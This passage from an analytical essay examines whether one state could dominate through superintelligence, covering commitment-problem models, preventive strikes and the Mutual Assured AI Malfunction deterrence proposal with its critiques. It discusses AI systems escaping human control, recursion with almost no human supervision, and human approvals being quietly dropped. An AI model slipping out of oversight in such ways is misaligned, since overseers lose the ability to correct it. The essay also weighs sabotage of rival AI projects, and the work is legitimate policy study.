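where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If *k* is 0.1 and two countries start at 1.2 and 1, the larger one initially grows at 12 percent a year and the smaller at 10 percent.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Rival's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 7 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 31% |
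| 8 | 30 | 5 | 14% |

Little seems to change for five years, and then the rival suddenly falls far behind. A few months later, the leader's economy becomes infinitely large under the formula, so the formula can describe only the period before growth runs into physical limits.

Trade complicates this, because when countries trade freely, the bigger trading bloc grows faster, rather than the bigger country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore has to produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow all the others combined. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that point, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States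 and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to learn to build its own. But even if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in 19 months. A government might consider that loss small compared with the benefit of permanent dominance.

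Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might also worry that some of them would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to leave anyone behind in the first place. The worry doesn't apply to a single country, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

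A lead of this kind may not last forever, because the leader will eventually run out of new technologies to discover and the others can then catch up. Forethought points out that the leader could still keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. A country that had 90 percent of the world's output and took 90 percent of the solar system would stay ahead even after it lost its technological lead.

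Most economists expect nothing so dramatic. Researchers at RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents might make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If a state with 40 percent of the world's power grew by 5.8 percent a year while its rivals grew by 2 percent, it would need about 11 years to hold more than half of it. Its rivals would have that time to copy whatever was making it grow faster.

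### Copying, theft and delay

Forethought treats copying as the strongest objection to its argument. A country behind the frontier can imitate technologies that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. OpenAI had made this easier when it announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed before answering, so rivals knew what to aim for.

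The gap between American and Chinese models is short by the standards of most technologies. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures cover only released models, and a company may hold back its best system for a while.

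A state that trails its rival by a fixed time keeps a constant share of the rival's power as long as growth is steady, whereas a state that grows more slowly than its rival keeps falling further behind. Suppose two states are otherwise equal, but one copies everything the other does seven months later. If power doubles every year, the follower always has about two-thirds of the leader's power. If power doubles every two months, the same lag leaves the leader about eleven times as strong. Copying can therefore maintain a balance only if the lag shrinks as growth speeds up.

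Spies could shorten the lag. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to try to steal a leading model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. This would save the thief the whole cost of research and training. They note that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked important information to the Soviet Union. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a state with a fifth of its rival's computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies.

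A lagging state may also find it harder to catch up just when it most needs to. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks will dry up once AI systems do the research. No human researcher will know the secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe, and no human spy will be able to get a job among the machines. The commenter also expects the leader's computers to become harder to break into as its AI improves. If this is right, the seven-month gap of recent years is a poor guide to what would follow, because it comes from a period when thousands of people in competing companies knew roughly how the models worked.

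Open trade would make it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest. An AI system can tell workers how to build a better robot, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. Forethought therefore expects competing American companies to sell their systems' advice abroad, so that German factories, for instance, would make the new machines. The US government could forbid these sales, but its companies would lose much of their revenue. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A bloc that extended the current export controls on AI chips would be the most likely to try, but a small group that had seized power at home might too.

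In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated and too subject to chance for intelligence alone to produce quick results. Even where AI helps, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. One state might be ahead in software and behind in robotics, and no single advance would let it dominate the others.

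This argument is persuasive about the next few years, but less persuasive about a fully developed superintelligence, since one that could run factories and laboratories by itself would remove some of the delays that Mazarr relies on. Uneven progress also gives no protection if a state gets ahead in detecting submarines. Mazarr accepts that a government that wrongly expected a sudden change could still act on that belief, but he reports that neither country seems to think this way now. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

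### The commitment problem

A growing lead does not by itself explain why anyone would fight. As in the earlier example of two states that dispute a territory, there is usually a division that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined why rational governments might fail to find one. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain that both would prefer to war.

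He traced preventive war to this second difficulty, which theorists call a *commitment problem*, and not to uneven growth as such. Suppose a state that is getting stronger promises its weaker neighbour a fair share of disputed territory for ever. In ten years the stronger state will be able to take all the territory, and no court or police force will hold it to its promise. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight now. Both states would gain if the promise could be made binding. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind pre-emptive attacks, where the advantage of striking first makes it hard to believe a promise not to strike.

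A small model makes it possible to say when a declining state would fight. Two states divide something worth 1 every year. The declining state expects a war now to win it a share *s*₀ for good, and a war next year to win it *s*₁. War costs it *c* in every year from then on, and it values each year's gains at *d* times those of the year before. For this state, war now is worth

(*s*₀ − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

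If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is everything. From next year the rival will give it only as much as it could get by fighting. So waiting is worth at most

1 + *d*(*s*₁ − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

The state fights if war now is worth more than that, which simplifies to

*s*₀ − *d* *s*₁ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

If *d* is 0.9, *c* is 0.2 and *s*₀ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.12. If the state expects its share to fall to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.41 and the state fights, because even receiving everything this year would not make up for what it will lose later. If it expects a fall to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095, and some peaceful bargain is better for both states. The threshold is about 0.42, so the state fights if it expects its share to fall by more than about eight percentage points within a year.

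Speed matters as much as the size of the fall. If the state's share goes from 50 percent to 10 in ten yearly steps of four points, it never has a reason to fight, because each year its rival can compensate it for the next small loss. This is the strongest support for Mazarr's view that gradual change is safer, and it holds even when the total change is large. In the earlier example of a state that doubles every year, its rivals' share of world power never falls by more than six points in a year. If that share is also what they expect from a war, they never fight, although they go from 60 percent to 14 in a decade. In the table, by contrast, the smaller country has no reason to attack for seven years, then attacks when it faces a fall from 31 percent to 14 within twelve months.

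Nuclear weapons raise *c*. If a war's losses each year were ten times the value of everything in dispute, the right-hand side would rise to 1.1. The left-hand side can never exceed 1, so no expected decline, however large, would give a state a reason to fight. The formula overstates the danger, because it assumes that the state will go to war next year if its rival makes no better offer. If a state that starts with half can instead give in and keep nothing, it has no reason to fight once *c* is above 0.4.

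Nuclear weapons also limit how far *s*₁ can fall. As the case of North Korea suggests, this holds however rich the rival becomes. That protection ends if the rival could later disarm the state, and domination by a rival that nobody can punish may be far worse than the loss of some territory. Suppose the state counts domination as a loss of *x* every year. With the same values of *d* and *s*₀, it has reason to fight when

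*c* < 0.4 + 0.9*x*.

If *x* is 1, the state will accept war damage of up to 1.3. It won't start a war that is certain to go nuclear, because the damage would be 10. But it would raid its rival's data centres if it thought the raid would preserve its half and had less than about a 13 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. To prefer a war that was certain to go nuclear, it would have to put *x* at almost 11, which would make domination slightly worse in its view than the nuclear war itself.

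So premise 3 depends heavily on premise 2. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive superintelligence, a state can fall far behind without fearing for its existence. If leaders believe he is wrong, even states that dread nuclear war may risk a limited attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 theory to this case and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state gets superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments. Commitments that even the strongest state could not break would remove the problem, but someone would have to build the means of enforcing them before one state's lead became decisive.

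### Whether racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to get it will have a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions give China and Russia a reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. American advocates have given them further reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for example, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

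On this account, secrecy makes matters worse whether or not it works. If rivals can steal the research, they will keep up, and the United States will gain little from the race. If they cannot steal it, they have to expect defeat and may attack. Strict security would also mean concentrating the project at a few guarded sites, where a single attack could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to beat them. The state might hide its progress, but a project of this size uses so much electricity, equipment and talent that foreign intelligence services would probably notice. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time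 to spare for making its system safe.

A rival could also hold back for fear of American nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that the rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited, particularly if it used hackers or conventional weapons. They cite a war game, run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states in second place in a race for advanced AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a game do not risk their own cities, and the argument depends on whether a real government would count on the other side's restraint.

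If racing is this dangerous, both sides would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state is racing, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2 − *p*. Racing is better only when *p* is above 8/9, so a state should hold back unless it is almost sure its rival is racing.

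The result depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two rational players end up with an outcome neither wants. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race this way. Katzke and Futerman put the value of winning alone so low because they think the winner would probably face a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the system. Someone who thinks a careful state could avoid all three will put a higher value on winning and expect cooperation to be harder.

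Mistrust can also produce a race among states that would all prefer to avoid one. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that, if it stops, China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate America. A government that cares only about national survival builds the system, because that is the smaller risk. Reliable evidence that China had stopped would reverse the choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as repeated interactions between the two countries instead of a single decision. States that meet repeatedly can begin with a small step and wait to see whether the other side follows, which makes trusting each other less risky.

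Katzke and Futerman address people who already believe that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, and they do not try to show that it would. They think that if military power improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. Rivals would then have much less reason to attack, and the United States much less reason to race. Their case against racing therefore holds even for readers who doubt its premises. But it supports premise 3 only to the extent that a decisive advantage is a real possibility or that governments think it is.

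### Why a state might hold back

Governments will not go to war over superintelligence unless they believe in it, and Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. A data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one training a system to help with tax returns. An attack is also not certain to succeed, because nobody knows whether hackers could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

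Rendall and colleagues still do not rule out preventive war. Great powers have started such wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. An AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war with several causes.

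Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have studied the risk of preventive war over AGI most directly. Their 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in all of them. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

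That second finding matters for a world of several superintelligences because such a world usually begins when one state loses its monopoly. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it to plan an attack and defend itself afterwards, whereas a state without it has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of what AGI will do. The most dangerous time may therefore come after the first state has built AGI, when a second is close to building its own. If the balance survived that period, one source of preventive war would be gone, though a later breakthrough could create another.

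Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, concludes from this research that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously may therefore make them more careful with their own systems but also more afraid of everyone else's. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly work for long, since they would find out for themselves as the systems improved, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

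It is uncertain what Chinese leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that those projects are secure enough to prevent it. It also suggests that China might not react, because influential people there seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China could see the decisive steps without recognising them, which would make an early attack less likely but increase the chance of a panicked attack later.

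### Preventive strikes, considered and carried out

The United States once debated whether to stop China, a hostile great power, from getting the bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from government records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials then studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan.

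Robert Johnson, a planner in the State Department, argued in 1964 that none of this was worthwhile, because a strike would delay the Chinese by a few years at most and a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. In the model's terms, they expected *s*₁ to be close to *s*₀. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. By then China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

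On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun to operate. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting a war with Iran, so it could do little in return. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid nevertheless backfired. Iraq's leaders had been hesitant about building a bomb before the raid, but afterwards they put far more people and money into a secret programme, which ended only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991.

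Iran is the most recent case. Israel began bombing its nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Afterwards, international inspectors could not establish the location of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again in a much wider campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it retaliated by firing missiles at Israel and neighbouring Gulf states and disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

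In all these cases the attackers struck only states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This supports the doubts Rendall and colleagues have about a war between the United States and China. It is less reassuring for a state that has no nuclear weapons and is trying to build a superintelligence. The record is also short, and no nuclear power has yet seen a rival come close to being able to disarm it. In 1964 American officials could wait because thousands of American warheads would still deter China after its first nuclear test.

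The two attacks on Iran also show that a state may have to repeat a preventive strike, since bombing destroys buildings more easily than knowledge. Robert Johnson thought that a delay of a few years was too short to justify the risk. With AI, a shorter delay might be enough. If two states each doubled their power every year, an attack that set one back a year would leave it half as strong as it would have been, and an attacker that had been slightly behind would take the lead. The target would then have the same reason to strike back at the attacker's data centres.

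## Mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence

If two rivals can each wreck the other's AI projects, fear of losing a project might keep both from trying to pull ahead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy along these lines in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

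### How the threat would work

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans build it and keep control, they may be able to dominate China. If they lose control, the system endangers everyone, including China. IAPS points out that an escaped superintelligence that disempowered both countries would be no better for China than American dominance. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the Americans to keep control or lose it. Ordinary weapons are different because a rival's failure, such as a missile exploding on the launch pad, is good news for its enemies.

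In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI systems. A country a few months ahead might use recursion to leap far beyond its rivals. People would also supervise very little of the work, so the danger of losing control would be greatest when progress was fastest.

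A state threatened by a rival's AI project would respond in steps. It would begin by spying on the project to gauge its progress. It could then secretly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. After that it might attack the project's computers openly or disrupt its supply of chips. Physical attacks on data centres and their power plants would come later, and the last step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI. At each stage the state can show how alarmed it is and still have something worse to threaten.

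Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the threat believable and limited. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would maintain their ability to spy and sabotage, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would avoid fortifying these centres heavily, since a rival might think they were preparing to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think a basic version could work without a treaty, and that inspections could later replace some of the spying.

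### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| What has to survive | Nuclear forces | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

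Hiding missile submarines makes MAD more stable, but a data centre that nobody can reach makes MAIM less stable, because its owner can race towards superintelligence without fear of sabotage.

Two policy researchers, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argued that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. A company whose training runs keep failing gets no closer to superintelligence, whether or not it knows who is causing the failures.

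They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they wrote, the United States attacked Iran again, so the comparison also suggests that states may have to repeat sabotage.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are only a rough guide to progress because satellite images don't show improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had relied on better algorithms and needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

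Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote. Chinese agencies probably have the easier task, because American companies guard their secrets poorly. Spying could itself cause trouble, since an agent who copies files to measure a rival's progress could also steal the rival's methods. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to plant false evidence that it was behind.

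It is dangerous both to miss a rival's bid for superintelligence and to mistake an ordinary project for one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is racing for superintelligence, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Suppose one large project in fifty is a bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence service recognises 90 percent of real bids but also mistakes 5 percent of ordinary projects for bids. Only about 27 percent of its alarms would then be real. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but waiting for certainty might mean missing a real bid.

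*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models a similar problem in which states try to gain power by arming. If a rival can see a state arming and would attack to stop it, the state does not arm and nobody fights. War becomes possible when the rival has to guess whether the state is arming.

A small game along these lines shows why. A state can race for superintelligence or hold back. A state that races gains 50 if it succeeds and loses 50 if its rival stops it. If it holds back and the rival attacks by mistake, it loses 20. The rival loses 100 if the state gets superintelligence and loses 20 by attacking, so the rival attacks if it thinks the chance that the state is racing is above 20 percent.

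If the rival's spies would detect more than half of all races, the state does better by holding back, and the rival leaves it alone. If they would detect only 30 percent, then in equilibrium the state races about 26 percent of the time, and the rival attacks 40 percent of the time when it detects no race. Four in five of these attacks hit a state that was holding back.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They expect MAIM to give states a reason to accept better monitoring, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Monitoring wouldn't have to be perfect, since in the game above, raising the detection rate from 30 percent to just over 50 percent would end both the racing and the mistaken attacks. But a government would have to admit inspectors from a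 country that had threatened to attack its projects, and that country could use the chips' reported locations to choose targets.

### Drawing the line

Governments also have to know which projects would provoke an attack. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that recursion could take only days or weeks, in which case a state that waited for it to begin would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years, and that governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

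The length of recursion affects whether a rival can respond in time. Suppose the rival needs two months to notice that recursion has begun, then two months for each of three steps up the escalation ladder. If recursion takes a year, the rival finishes all three steps with four months to spare, but if it takes three weeks, recursion ends before the rival notices it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is a usable red line, because attacking would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems were building the next generation entirely by themselves. The word "entirely" makes this line hard to police. A company has not crossed it if its systems do 95 percent of the research and a few people approve the experiments. The company could then drop the approvals, and nobody outside would see any change.

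They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Neither comparison fits very well. Everyone would notice a blackout across the United States, but a state could cross the line into recursion in secret. A court can settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but no court has that authority over the United States and China.

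Hendrycks and Khoja argue that continual talks would make the limits clearer. If talks failed, a mild attack could warn a state that its project had gone too far. Under MAIM, states can delay a rival's project anonymously, but a warning works only if the target knows who sent it and why. A training run that fails for no obvious reason may look like a software fault.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

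Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a rival, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. It may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Abecassis similarly argued that sabotage would do too little harm to a determined state to deter it.

Suppose a state would gain *G* from superintelligence and would lose *K* if a rival sabotaged its project, beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. If *s* is the chance that sabotage works, the threat deters only when

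*s* × *K* > (1 − *s*) × *G*.

If *G* is 100 and *K* is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter the project. If the rival would also do 90 in damage elsewhere, *K* rises to 100 and a success rate just above 50 percent is enough. The most severe steps on the escalation ladder therefore matter to deterrence even if no state ever takes them. Without further punishment, MAIM depends almost entirely on stopping the project.

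Mazarr thinks this is impractical because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt, at least for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project would take time and money that its owner would rather spend on research.

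The two sides partly have different goals for sabotage in mind. A saboteur might be able to delay the leading project for a few months by disabling only the few sites that train its best models, but might have to disable hundreds of sites repeatedly to keep a whole country from ever building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could steer a state away from the riskiest methods, slow it down and show whether it was prepared to negotiate, even if it did not always prevent superintelligence.

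Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also suspected that governments might not see the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. American analysts have since begun to discuss the options in public. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called on the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force could keep China from achieving AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Nobody has adopted these measures as policy, but the report gives Chinese planners a reason to start fortifying data centres.

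### The risk of a hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues mainly feared that MAIM would make both sides nervous. Each would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough that nobody knew how to recognise, and might start a war over a misunderstanding. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack, so its rivals would be tempted to strike early.

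Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these pressures come from the race itself. They argue that a government that feared domination would consider attacking even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that a series of small, escalating steps at least gives it options short of war. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think this better describes the bid for total dominance, and they regard sabotage as self-defence.

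The danger would probably exist even without MAIM. Whether MAIM reduces it depends partly on what a first attack would achieve. If the United States destroyed China's largest data centres, China could still use its missiles and human hackers against American ones. Both countries would lose their projects, and the United States would have gained little by going first. But if China's best hackers were AI systems running in those data centres, the attack would also weaken China's ability to respond. The incentive to strike first therefore grows as states rely more on AI to carry out sabotage.

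The threat of sabotage isn't mutual when a country has little AI of its own, because its rivals have no important project to sabotage in return. They would have to deter it with other threats. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for instance, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

Another difficulty appears in Philip Root's game model for RAND, which has two players, the United States and China, and begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

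The following payoffs, chosen only for illustration, have this structure. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 1 |

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing, so that nobody has to carry it out. In Root's basic model, however, both states sabotage, because a country's payoff is 1 higher if it does, whatever its rival does. Each ends up with 1, when each would have had 4 if neither had sabotaged.

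Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that could follow a breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The threat of punishment in a later round, which often helps people cooperate, is weaker here because a state that wins a decisive advantage in one round may leave its rival unable to punish it.

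In a final extension, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and systems with the wrong aims. These risks could make cooperation possible. In the table, suppose each country that chooses sabotage also adds a shared danger that costs each country 2. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 3 instead of 5, and if both sabotage, each gets −3. A country that cooperates gets 4 if its rival does the same and −2 if it doesn't, so cooperating is better whatever the rival does. This holds whenever the added danger costs each country more than 1. Governments might therefore compete for years and cooperate only once the danger had grown large enough to frighten them both, provided they recognised it in time.

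### Three alternatives

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses the rule that AI projects should stay vulnerable. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather as much intelligence on those programmes as they could, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make itself hard to hurt by hiding and dispersing its AI infrastructure, keeping spare capacity, and preparing its power grid, emergency services and population for attacks that used AI. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM would make first strikes the basis of the system.

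His proposal suits the gradual arrival of superintelligence that he expects. It is riskier if one state suddenly pulls ahead, because its rivals will have promised not to interfere and will find its projects hard to reach. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Hardening also takes time. If China needed three years to disperse its data centres, an American government that feared a Chinese lead might attack during those years, while it was still easy.

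*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two RAND researchers, also favours resilience. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The paper proposes that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare counters to the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

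Good countermeasures would make a lead less valuable. The government in the earlier example valued its own cities at 1,000 and permanent safety from its rivals at 500, so only a chance of retaliation above 50 percent would deter it. If the rivals' countermeasures reduced the expected gain to 100, a chance above 10 percent would be enough. But a country may need a superintelligence of its own to counter weapons designed by one. AGI Rideout is therefore more promising for powers that are nearly level than for those far behind.

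A third proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, combines MAIM with international control. Most of the world's advanced chips would go into a few secure facilities run by an international organisation, which would develop safe AI and monitor its use. The organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules. A large minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could turn off the chips with a separate switch. As a last resort, in case someone captured the organisation, a single state could attack the facilities, which would be in remote places for that reason.

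A 30 percent threshold requires three of ten equal members to agree, but if there were only three members, any one of them could turn off everyone's chips, giving each great power a veto and a means of blackmail. An enemy that broke into the switch could also disable every facility at once. The larger difficulty is getting the leading states to hand over their chips and proving that none has kept some back. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments did not grasp its scale until scientists defected. A hidden AI project might need far fewer people, though it would still need chips and electricity.

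### Once several states have superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues intended MAIM mainly for the years before anyone has superintelligence, and did not expect the standoff to last for decades. Once several states have superintelligence, it is too late to stop them from building it, so the threat of sabotage can help keep the balance only if it serves another purpose.

Sabotage could hardly take a superintelligence away from a careful owner. A finished model is a set of files, and the owner can keep copies in many places. If there were 50 copies and an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 8 percent. The owner could also keep a few copies on disconnected machines deep underground. Storing them there would take little power, though running the model would take a great deal.

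Destroying the computers that run the model would still weaken a state. If it lost 60 percent of its computing power, it would keep its superintelligence but could run only 40 percent as many copies. If its computing power had been doubling every year, the loss would undo about 16 months of growth. A nuclear force that lost the same share might still be able to destroy an enemy's cities, so its owner would remain almost as safe as before. But any loss of computing power would make a state less competitive in research and industry, particularly if its rivals kept growing.

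Sabotage could therefore still deter, but through the threat of punishment. A country that ran its hospitals, factories and power grid with AI would have much to fear from an attack on its data centres, and could threaten the same in return. This would resemble MAD on a smaller scale, and would also require each side's means of retaliation to survive a first attack.

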